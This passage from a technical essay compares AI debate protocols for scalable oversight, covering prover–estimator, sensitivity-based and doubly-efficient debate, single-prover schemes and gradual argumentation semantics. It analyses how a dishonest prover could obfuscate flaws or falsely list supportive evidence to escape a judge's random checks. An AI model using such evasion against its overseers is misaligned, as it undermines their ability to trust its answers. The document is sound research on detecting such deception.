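Suppose an honest prover has an argument of a thousand steps, all true and all necessary, and a dishonest prover has one of the same length with a single hidden flaw. An estimator can respond to both by predicting that exactly one step is false and giving each step a 0.999 probability of being true. The honest prover gains 0.001 whichever step she sends to the judge. The dishonest prover gains the same 0.001 in 999 debates out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining one. Their results are identical until the judge checks the flawed step, which takes about as many debates as the argument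 has steps.

Barnes saw two broad hopes: obfuscated arguments might rarely come up in practice, or a protocol might use knowledge that the debaters have but the judge lacks. In the primality example, debaters who understand the mathematics can quickly tell whether a proposed lemma in the honest argument is correct, whereas nobody can quickly find the factor that would refute the dishonest one. A protocol that used this difference could accept some honest arguments that are both large and delicate. Prover–estimator debate can't accept them, because the estimator never has to defend its doubt about any particular step.

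Brown-Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have shown that most questions have stable arguments. In their post, Brown-Cohen and Irving credit Barnes's original account with the point that completeness needs stability, and present the paper as one route to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard the definition as progress because researchers can use it to identify which arguments recursive debate can reward and what to look for when it fails. Li and colleagues have since proved that any protocol limited to querying the judge faces a barrier set by the same quantity.

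The correction strengthens Barnes's position. In 2025, Barnes could be answered with a theorem that enough independent evidence would make any suitable argument stable, but that theorem is no longer available. Barnes had also objected that the 2025 definition excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all its steps. The corrected definition admits such arguments, but the reward for honesty falls as they get longer.

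Irving added in the discussion that, besides being stable, the argument must be compact, and the prover must know the answers to her own subclaims. Without that last requirement, one could make almost anything stable by encoding a long computation as a polynomial over a finite field (a number system with finitely many elements). If the field is large enough, two different polynomials of low degree disagree at nearly every point, so a single mistake shows up almost everywhere and a few random checks will find it. But computing the polynomial's value at even one point can take as much computation as the original problem, so the prover couldn't answer the questions she had created.

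Only experiments can settle how often people's questions have arguments that are stable, compact and within the prover's knowledge. Jacob Pfau proposed a test in the same discussion. The debaters can see a textbook's proof of theorem X but the judge can't, and the question is whether the proof uses theorem Y. A dishonest debater can offer a different, correct proof of X, so the judge can't find the answer by checking the mathematics. The debaters have to argue about which proof a textbook would naturally choose, and Pfau found it unclear what independent evidence for that would look like.

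## A debate protocol that tests sensitivity instead of asking for probabilities

Li and colleagues designed a protocol that covers the same stable arguments without an estimator. The prover labels each of her subclaims true or false. Her opponent checks how easily mistakes in those labels could overturn her claim, then picks a subclaim at random to debate next.

### The rules

Everyone agrees in advance on the aggregator, the number of layers d and a limit ρ on sensitivity (fractional block sensitivity, as before). The prover declares the main claim true or false. Then, in each layer:

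1. The prover splits the current claim into subclaims and answers every one of them true or false. The aggregator, applied to these answers, must return the answer she gave for the current claim. If it doesn't, she loses.
2. The opponent calculates how sensitive the aggregator is at her answers. If the result is above ρ, she loses.
3. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random. Its chance of being picked is its weight in the dual linear program divided by the sum of all the weights. It becomes the current claim, and the prover has to defend the answer she gave for it.

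After the last layer, the judge answers the remaining claim. The prover wins if the judge agrees with her.

Suppose she claims that six of the nine trials favour the drug, when most don't. Then at most four do, so she has misreported at least two of the six. The dual program gives each of the six a weight of 1/2 and the other three a weight of 0, so the opponent picks each of the six with probability 1/6. He finds a misreported trial with probability at least 1/3, even if he knows nothing about the trials.

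She might try claiming a different number. If exactly four trials favour the drug and the limit is 3, her options are:

| Trials she says favour the drug | False answers she needs | Sensitivity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | She loses at once |
| 6 | 2 | 3 | Caught with probability 1/3 |
| 7 | 3 | 7/3 | Caught with probability 3/7 |
| 9 | 5 | 9/5 | Caught with probability 5/9 |

A bare majority takes only one lie but fails the sensitivity check, and a larger majority takes more lies, which are easier to hit.

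With three layers of such votes, a single run exposes a false main claim with probability at least (1/3)³, or 1/27. An honest prover with a stable argument never loses, so one loss in a series of runs is enough to reject an answer. Eighty runs catch a false main claim with 95% probability, and the judge answers 80 questions, compared with 729 for checking every smallest claim. If the opponent picked evenly from all nine trials each time, he would need 272 runs to reach the same probability, because he would waste a third of his picks on trials that the prover lists as unfavourable.

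### Why random picks are enough

To prove that a lie faces at least this risk, suppose the prover's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. If every answer in B were corrected, all the subclaims would have correct answers, and the aggregator would return the correct answer to the current claim instead of hers. B is therefore nonempty and a sensitive block.

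The dual weights within any sensitive block add up to at least 1. All the weights together add up to the sensitivity, which is at most ρ if she passed the check. So the opponent picks from B with probability at least 1/ρ, and the prover then has to defend another wrong answer. Repeating this over d layers gives

P(the prover loses) ≥ 1/ρ^d

This argument holds however hard the flaw is to find, because a random pick is as likely to hit a hidden flaw as an obvious one in the same place. The prover therefore gains nothing by obfuscating. Barnes and Christiano concluded in 2020 that a judge can trust an argument only if random picks would have found a flaw if there were one. The sensitivity check enforces that condition, and an opponent who has no idea where the flaw is does best by picking according to the dual weights.

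The protocol is still restricted to stable arguments. With a limit of 3, a prover who presents a correct twenty-step proof as one layer loses before anyone checks any of the steps, just as she would if one of them were false.

### What honesty earns

The guarantee of 1/ρ^d applies to every question separately, whereas prover–estimator debate limits a dishonest prover's gains only on average.

The estimator also had to suit one particular prover, which is why the earlier guarantee concerned a Stackelberg equilibrium. Here the opponent can use the same procedure against every prover. Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that neither has a reason to abandon it whatever the other does. This is accurate for the prover when she has a stable argument, because honesty then wins every run. It is slightly inaccurate for the opponent, because if he happens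 to know which trial she has misreported, he does better by picking that one.

The opponent may need almost no training, since ordinary code could solve the linear program and make the random pick. This would avoid the trouble Guan and Hou had in teaching a small model to estimate probabilities, although the prover would still have to learn to produce relevant subclaims.

However, a prover without a stable argument can do better by lying. Suppose exactly five of the nine trials favour the drug. If she lists only those five, the sensitivity is 5 and she loses at once. If she falsely adds a sixth, she passes the check, and the opponent picks the false one only one time in six. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because her answer to the main claim is right and the theorem covers only wrong ones. But training on such questions would teach her to exaggerate her evidence. In prover–estimator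 debate she never says which trials favour the drug, so she can't add a false one to a list.

### A limit for protocols that can only ask

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from asking questions. In their proof, every claim in a tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and a checker can see the whole tree and ask m questions about the smallest claims. However the checker chooses the questions, there is some set of smallest claims whose answers, if reversed, would overturn the main claim, and the checker has a probability of at most m/ρ^d of asking about at least one of them. If the checker asks about none of them, it can't tell whether their answers have been reversed.

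The checker needs at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions to be right with probability 0.95 in both situations. For three layers of nine-trial votes, that minimum is 25, and the protocol used 80. A better protocol might therefore use fewer questions, but the number would still grow at the same rate. The bound applies to every such tree, not only to specially constructed bad cases.

The "checker" in this proof is the opponent and the judge combined, so the count includes questions that the opponent answers by predicting what people would say. A protocol can therefore still ask people very few questions if the opponent does more work. The proof also requires every smallest claim to rest on a different question. If all twenty steps of a proof depended on the same fact, one question would settle them all.

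The most important premise is that the judge is a black box, which the debaters can query but not inspect. Classical interactive proofs avoid limits like this one by using the definition of the computation itself. Doing the same here would require "reading the code" of human judgement, which Li and colleagues consider implausible. They leave open whether a protocol could instead exploit the prover's limited computing power, or the opponent's ability to solve the same problems as the prover. Barnes similarly hopes to use knowledge that the debaters have and the judge lacks.

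### Writing everything out, or doing without an opponent

Doubly-efficient debate, introduced by Brown-Cohen and colleagues in 2023, moves almost all the work from the judge to the debaters. The prover writes out every step of an argument that people could in principle check in full. The opponent points to a false step, and the judge checks only that step. "Doubly efficient" means that the honest debater needs little more computation than the argument takes, and the judge's work doesn't grow with the argument's length. The honest side wins even if the other side has unlimited computing power.

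For the three layers of votes, the prover would write out answers to all 729 smallest claims, the opponent would read them, and the judge would answer one question. This scheme also works for arguments that aren't stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a legal contract in which a misplaced comma can cost millions. The sensitivity is very high because every passage has to be right, but a contract is short enough for an opponent to read in full. The scheme fails when the complete argument is too long to write, the case recursion was meant to handle.

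Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater. They object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which has an incentive to tell the truth. In their main cryptographic protocol, a single prover has to convince a verifier:

1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question it puts to the judge, with the answers. She sends the verifier a short code that commits her to this list, so that she can reveal single entries later but can't change them.
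2. She proves cryptographically that the computation, given these answers, asks these questions and produces the result she claims.
3. The verifier chooses 2/ε entries at random. She reveals them, and the judge checks the answers.

The computation must be ε-robust, which means that its result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the judge's answers are wrong. The prover can therefore change the result only by falsifying more than that fraction, and the probability that the random checks then catch none of the false answers is at most 1/e², or about 0.14.

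If two thirds of a large body of papers support a claim, ε is about 1/6, so 12 checks are enough however many papers there are. With the dual weights, seven checks make the chance of missing every lie just as small, because every check goes to a paper that the prover lists as supportive and catches a lie with probability 1/4. Li and colleagues point out that ε-robustness always implies a sensitivity of at most 1/ε, which here gives a bound of 6, while the true sensitivity is 4.

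Chen and colleagues also motivate their work with a long contract, but a contract in which every passage must be right isn't robust. They suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer, but that wouldn't help much here. With nine people judging each of a thousand passages, five wrong answers about one passage would change the verdict, so ε could be no more than 4/9,000. The verifier would then need 4,500 checks, compared with only 1,000 for asking one person about every passage.

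A second result doesn't require robustness and needs only one question, but the judge's answers must come from a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. Although a database can be put in that form, nobody has suggested how to do the same for human judgement. Assuming this is possible would give the judge the kind of internal structure that the lower bound excludes.

| Scheme | What it requires of the argument | Questions for the judge | What else it needs |
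|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly-efficient debate | Short enough to write out in full | A fixed number | An opponent who can spot a false step |
| Prover–estimator debate | A stable tree | One per debate, with about ρ^d debates for a useful training signal | An estimator matched to the prover |
| Sensitivity-based debate | A stable tree | One per run, with about ρ^d runs | An aggregator that the opponent can analyse |
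| Single prover, robust computation | An explicit computation that tolerates a fraction ε of wrong answers | About 1/ε | Cryptography the prover can't break |
| Single prover, low-degree judge | An explicit computation | One | The same cryptography, and a judge with algebraic structure |

The verifier in the last two rows needs a description of the whole computation before the proof starts, whereas a debater can invent subclaims during the debate. Chen and colleagues list the case where nobody can describe the computation as an open problem. Their objection to debate hardly applies to the sensitivity-based protocol, though, because the opponent in that protocol doesn't need the prover's abilities.

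### Whether debate still needs probabilities

There is a strong argument for dropping the probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced the estimator because an opponent can't be expected to find a hidden flaw, and the new protocol handles such flaws with a random pick. All four of its inventors also worked on the July 2026 revision of prover–estimator debate. The new protocol has a stronger guarantee and a simpler proof, and its opponent doesn't have to learn anything about the prover. In both protocols, the number of debates needed grows like ρ^d. A developer who only wants to know whether an answer has a stable argument behind it would gain little from an estimator.

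One reason to keep probabilities is that a prover may be unsure of her subclaims. As before, say she has an independent 0.1 chance of misreading each of the nine trials. Her main claim is then true with probability 0.913, but all six of her favourable readings are right with probability only 0.531. If one loss is enough to reject her answer, then with enough runs she loses in the other 47% of cases, even though her main claim is true in most of them. Against an honest estimator, who gives each favourable trial a probability of 0.9, she would receive on average 0.101 of a possible 0.111.

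The judge could tolerate some losses instead. With one layer this works reasonably well, since an honest prover who misreads one of the six claims loses a sixth of the runs, while a prover defending a false main claim loses at least a third. With three layers, a prover defending a false main claim might lose only 1 run in 27, while an honest prover who misreads a tenth of the smallest claims loses about 1 in 10. A judge who makes occasional mistakes causes the same problem. The formal guarantees of both protocols assume that the prover knows the answers and that the judge is right, so this argument is about how the protocols would behave in practice.

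People may also disagree about one of the smallest claims, and the second version of doubly-efficient debate uses probabilities to handle this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover says that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in a particular study. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks a sample of people and compares the share who find a clear flaw with the prover's figure.

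That version also needs a stability condition. If every such probability shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K × δ, for some constant K. The number of ratings needed grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. The constants in the published protocol are impractical, since one disputed step needs about 20 million ratings when K is 1, but the proof wasn't optimized to make them small. Sensitivity-based debate could handle disagreement by asking whether most people would see a flaw, but it would then treat 51% of people seeing one the same as 99%.

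Probabilities might also give models more feedback to learn from. In the three-layer example, a lying prover can win 26 runs out of 27, and each run ends only in a win or a loss. An estimator's probabilities allow a reward in every round. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also suggest having both models read an argument step by step, then comparing the probabilities they assign to each step being true. This produces a signal for every step without consulting the judge. It is unknown whether models would learn faster this way, and Li and colleagues report no experiments.

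Even the new opponent could use estimates to improve his picks. If he believes that the flaw in a twenty-step proof is in the first half, and the limit on sensitivity is high enough to allow the proof, he could follow that belief half the time and the dual weights the other half. He would then find the flaw with probability 0.075 if he is right and 0.025 if he is wrong, compared with 0.05 from the dual weights alone.

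The last reason concerns the aggregator. To calculate sensitivity, the opponent has to know which changes to the prover's answers would change the result. This is easy if the rule is a vote, but much harder if it is a specialist's judgement of what nine trials of uneven quality show together, because the opponent might need the specialist's verdict on many of the 512 possible combinations. Li and colleagues assume a simple rule that everyone agrees on at the start. Prover–estimator debate also formally assumes an agreed rule, but applies it to only one randomly drawn combination per round. A specialist could do that by hand, though someone would still have to estimate ρ to set the stakes.

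## Stability in gradual semantics and in debate

ρ-stability limits how much small errors in the subclaims can change the claim above them. For a gradual semantics, there are three separate questions: whether the calculation settles on any strengths at all, whether those strengths move only a little when the base scores do, and whether the verdict stays the same. (The verdict here is "true" if the claim ends above 0.5, as in the claim-checking systems.) A formula can settle and move smoothly, and still give a verdict that a tiny change reverses.

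Gradual argumentation also has an axiom called stability, which Mossakowski and Neuhaus (2018) list as essential in *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs*. It requires only that an argument without attackers or supporters keep its base score, so it has no bearing on errors.

### Whether the calculation settles

On a tree, the strength of every argument can always be computed in a single pass. The argument trees that language models write and the layers of claims in a debate therefore need no extra assumption for the strengths to converge.

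In a graph with cycles, for example when two arguments attack each other, the calculation starts every argument at its base score and repeatedly recomputes all the strengths. Whether the strengths converge depends on slopes, meaning how much an output can change per unit of change in an input. Mossakowski and Neuhaus studied formulas that first add up the strengths of attackers and supporters, then adjust the base score. They proved that the strengths converge if the slope of the second step always stays below M and no argument has more than 1/M incoming links. Under the Euler-based semantics, that slope stays below 1/4, so convergence is guaranteed when no argument has more than four incoming links.

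Potyka extended this to other ways of combining strengths, including DF-QuAD's. Each argument's combining step and adjusting step have slopes, and λ is the largest product of the two for any argument in the graph. If λ is below 1, each round of recomputing multiplies the distance between any two sets of strengths by at most λ. Exactly one set of strengths then stays unchanged when recomputed, and after k rounds every strength is within λ^k of its value in that set. With λ at 0.5, ten rounds bring the error below 0.001.

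Without this condition, the strengths may never settle, even with only two arguments. In Potyka's example, the arguments start at 0.9 and 0.1, and each attacks itself and supports the other. DF-QuAD takes them to 0.18 and 0.82, then to 0.96 and 0.04, then to 0.06 and 0.94, and they end up swapping between 0 and 1 forever. The strengths 0.643 and 0.357 would satisfy the formula, but the calculation keeps overshooting them. It does reach them if each round moves the strengths only halfway to their recomputed values. Potyka instead lets the strengths change continuously, each moving towards its recomputed value at a speed equal to the remaining gap. He knew of no graph on which this fails, but had no general proof that it works.

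Another remedy is to divide the combined strength of the attackers and supporters by a constant before adjusting the base score. This lowers the slope, so more graphs meet the condition, but it also reduces the arguments' influence. Suppose an argument at 0.9 has one attacker, also at 0.9. Quadratic Energy lowers the argument to 0.50 without the constant, but only to 0.87 with a constant of 5. Ten such attackers lower it to 0.01 without the constant and 0.21 with it.

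Potyka proved that this trade-off holds for all guarantees of this kind. No strength can move further from its base score than the slope of the adjusting step times the largest possible combined strength. If the Euler-based adjustment counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter, the calculation settles on every graph, but no argument can end more than 0.25 from its base score. Potyka calls a semantics open-minded if enough evidence can bring any argument arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. None of the semantics he knew to settle on every graph was open-minded. Potyka and Booth later returned to the problem in *Balancing Open-Mindedness and Conservativeness in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*.

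### How far a strength can move

The same slopes limit how much an error in one argument can change the argument above it. They follow from the formulas:

- In DF-QuAD, a change of ε in one child changes the difference between the support and attack totals by at most ε. The formula then multiplies this by 1 − τ or by τ, where τ is the parent's base score. The slope is at most max(τ, 1 − τ).
- In Quadratic Energy, the curve α²/(1 + α²) has slope 2α/(1 + α²)². This is largest when α is 1/√3, where it equals about 0.65. The slope for one child is therefore at most 0.65 × max(τ, 1 − τ). (Potyka's published limit has 2 in place of 0.65, which is correct but looser than necessary.)
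- In the Euler-based semantics, the slope is at most (1 − τ²)/4.

If q children change together, the parent can change by up to q times as much. For a claim with a neutral base score, the limits per unit of change are:

| | One child | Nine children together |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Quadratic Energy | 0.32 | 2.9 |
| Euler-based | 0.19 | 1.7 |

An error in the claim's own base score can also affect its final score. DF-QuAD and Quadratic Energy never magnify the error, but the Euler-based semantics can. Suppose a claim has six supporters at 0.9 and no attackers. Under the Euler-based semantics, a base score of 0 gives a final score of 0, but a base score of 0.01 gives a final score of 0.69.

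Mossakowski and Neuhaus include a continuity axiom to exclude chaotic behaviour, in which small differences in starting weights produce very different strengths. The Euler-based formula is continuous, so it satisfies the axiom despite this example. Continuity guarantees that a small enough change has a small effect, but a change of 0.01 may not be small enough.

*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares the three formulas for an argument with a single attacker or supporter, and concludes that their sensitivity to base scores differs substantially. Under DF-QuAD, the attacker's or supporter's score dominates the result. Under Quadratic Energy, that score and the argument's own base score have comparable influence, and an attacker with a score of 1 halves the argument's strength. Under the Euler-based semantics, the strength of an argument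 with a base score near 0 or 1 hardly changes. This last finding doesn't hold for larger groups, as the example with six supporters shows.

### The nine trials with slightly different scores

In the nine-trial case, each of the six supporters and three attackers had a strength of 0.9. Suppose a second reader has a little less confidence in the favourable trials and gives them 0.8, but gives the unfavourable ones 1.0. No score has changed by more than 0.1. The last column below shows how far all nine scores would have to shift against the claim, by the same amount each and stopping at 1, before the verdict changed:

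| | First reader | Second reader | Shift that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.5005 | 0.49997 | 0.071 |
| Quadratic Energy | 0.940 | 0.882 | 0.4 |
| Euler-based | 0.911 | 0.814 | 0.4 |

DF-QuAD's strength changes by only about 0.0005, far less than the other two, yet DF-QuAD is the only one whose verdict changes from "true" to "false". Its two totals are both so close to 1 that the claim's strength starts almost exactly at the threshold. The Euler-based strength changes almost two hundred times as much but stays well above 0.5.

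The semantics differ in the same way when the claim's own base score changes. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.499 changes DF-QuAD's verdict. The Euler-based verdict changes only if the base score falls below about 0.07. Quadratic Energy returns "true" for any base score, because six trials against three raise the claim's strength to 0.879 even when its base score is 0.

A verdict is secure when the claim's strength is further from the threshold than errors can move it, and a smooth formula alone doesn't ensure this. For a neutral claim with nine children, Quadratic Energy lets the strength move by at most 2.9 per unit of change, and the claim is 0.44 above the threshold. The verdict is therefore guaranteed to survive errors of up to 0.15 per trial in any direction. This bound is conservative, since the verdict actually survives shifts of almost 0.4.

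Small errors in the scores can change the verdict in small trees too. In the example about Kepler's works, the supporting argument had a score of 0.85 and the objection 0.70. With a neutral claim, the verdict changes under all three formulas once the supporting argument's score falls by more than 0.075 and the objection's rises by more than 0.075. Models' confidence in an argument could easily be wrong by that much.

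A stable verdict may still be wrong. If we treat the second reader's scores as probabilities, each favourable reading has a 0.2 chance of error and the unfavourable ones are certainly right. The majority then favours the drug with probability 0.655 if the errors are independent, but only 0.40 if they always come in pairs. Quadratic Energy gives 0.882 in both cases.

### Research on changing the base scores

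Most published work is about how to change a result rather than how stable it is. The motivating example in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is a rejected credit application. The system accepts an application if the argument for acceptance ends up stronger than the argument for rejection. The applicant wants to know which base scores would have to change to reverse that order. The method searches for such changes within a permitted set of scores and prioritizes those that are smallest in total.

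That total also measures how fragile a verdict is. If the verdict depends on a threshold, one can add an unconnected argument that stays at 0.5 and compare the claim with it. For the nine trials under DF-QuAD, the smallest total is just under 0.1, because raising one unfavourable trial from 0.9 to almost 1 is enough to change the verdict. Under Quadratic Energy, it is just over 2.7, equivalent to lowering three favourable trials from 0.9 to 0 and slightly weakening another, so that the three that remain just fail to balance the unfavourable ones.

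Kampik and colleagues use a heuristic search, which often finds suitable changes in small layered graphs. The size of any change it finds is an upper bound on the verdict's robustness. If it finds none, a change may still exist, so a failed search doesn't show that the verdict is safe. They also mention semifactual explanations, which describe roughly the largest change that leaves an outcome as it is. These bear more directly on whether a verdict would stay the same.

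*CE-QArg* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2024) looks for changes that bring one argument to a desired strength. This is a special case of the problem Kampik and colleagues study.

Another group of papers works backwards from final strengths to starting weights, in graphs with attacks but no supports. *The Inverse Problem for Argumentation Gradual Semantics* (2022) gives an algorithm for finding starting weights that lead to a chosen result. It cites earlier research on whether small changes in weights affect the conclusions, and describes a formal analysis of sensitivity to starting weights as a long-term goal. *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025) addresses the case where people are unsure what the final strengths should be.

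In *Abstract Weighted Based Gradual Semantics in Argumentation Theory*, Libman, Oren and Yun (2024) proved that for one family of attack-only formulas, different starting weights always give different final strengths, and that strengths vary continuously with weights and weights with strengths. This rules out sudden jumps but doesn't by itself limit how steep the changes are. In one of their examples, the argument with the highest of four starting weights, 0.92, ranks first under one formula and last under another, so even with exactly the right weights, its rank would depend on the choice of formula.

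None of these works seems to offer a counterpart to ρ-stability, a guarantee that no combination of errors up to a given size can overturn a conclusion.

### The assumptions side by side

| | Prover–estimator debate | Gradual semantics |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The estimator's probabilities, compared with the true values | Base scores, compared with other scores someone might give |
| Dependence between errors | Any pattern the marginals allow | Not represented |
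| Growth per layer | At most ρ | At most q times the slope for one child |
| What has to satisfy the condition | The honest prover's decomposition | The formula, for smoothness; each graph with its scores, for the verdict |
| If the condition fails | A true claim may be rejected | A strength still comes out |

ρ-stability measures errors from the correct answers, which are always true or false. Gradual semantics has no such reference point, so its slopes compare two sets of scores without implying that either is right. Even so, ρ-stability has more in common with the survival of a verdict than with smoothness. For a vote, ρ depends on how far the result is from the threshold. If five of the nine trials favour the drug instead of six, ρ rises from 3 to 5. Under Quadratic Energy, the shift that reverses the verdict falls from 0.4 to 0.1.

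The treatment of dependence matters even where the two limits agree. In the better drawing of the twenty-step proof, the conclusion starts at 1 and each step's possible failure attacks it. DF-QuAD's limit is 20 times the error per step, the same as ρ for an AND of twenty true steps. If each possible failure rises from 0 to 0.05, both limits allow the conclusion to fall from 1 to 0. An estimator can take it to 0, but under DF-QuAD, which treats the failures as independent, it falls only to 0.358.

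With several layers, the limits multiply. Suppose every claim rests on nine others, there are three layers, every claim above the lowest layer has a neutral base score, and only the scores at the bottom change. An error there can grow by a factor of up to 91 under DF-QuAD, 25 under Quadratic Energy and 4.8 under the Euler-based semantics. In a debate, if every vote is six to three, the factor is at most 27. (No strength or probability can change by more than 1, so large factors matter only for very small errors.)

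The low factor of the Euler-based semantics also has a drawback, because a formula that dampens errors also dampens corrections. This is Potyka's trade-off on a tree. Suppose a neutral claim has one neutral supporter, which has another, which rests on a single piece of evidence. If that evidence proves worthless and its strength drops from 1 to 0, the main claim falls by 0.125 under DF-QuAD, at most 0.034 under Quadratic Energy and less than 0.007 under the Euler-based semantics. In a debate, if the aggregator makes each claim true exactly when the one below it is, a false claim at the bottom makes the main claim false.

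The two approaches also differ in who is responsible for stability. In debate, the honest prover has to find a stable decomposition, but she needs only one, even if many unstable ones exist. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to lead her to it, because she loses on average when she uses the others. In gradual argumentation, researchers can show once that a formula is smooth, but whether a verdict is safe depends on the particular graph and scores. Nobody is responsible for checking this, and whoever draws the graph gains nothing by arranging the evidence to move the conclusion further from the threshold.

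If the honest prover has no stable decomposition, the debate may reject a true claim. In the sensitivity-based protocol, the failed sensitivity check at least shows why.

A gradual semantics gives a sign of trouble only when the strengths never settle, in which case Kampik and colleagues treat them as undefined. It gives no sign that a verdict is fragile. For the second reader of the nine trials, a system using DF-QuAD would return "false" at a strength of 0.49997, just as it would at 0.05.

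On a tree, the system could easily warn when a verdict depends on differences smaller than the uncertainty in its scores. Each argument affects the main claim along a single path, so it either helps or hurts the claim, and under all three formulas raising an argument's base score never lowers its own strength. The system could therefore run the formula twice, once with every score shifted against the claim and once with every score shifted in its favour, and give the warning if the resulting range includes 0.5. With shifts of 0.1 in the trials' scores, the claim's strength ranges from 0.49997 to 0.504 under DF-QuAD and from 0.882 to 0.964 under Quadratic Energy. This check would cover errors in the scores, but not the wrong links or the shared mistakes that ρ-stability allows for.
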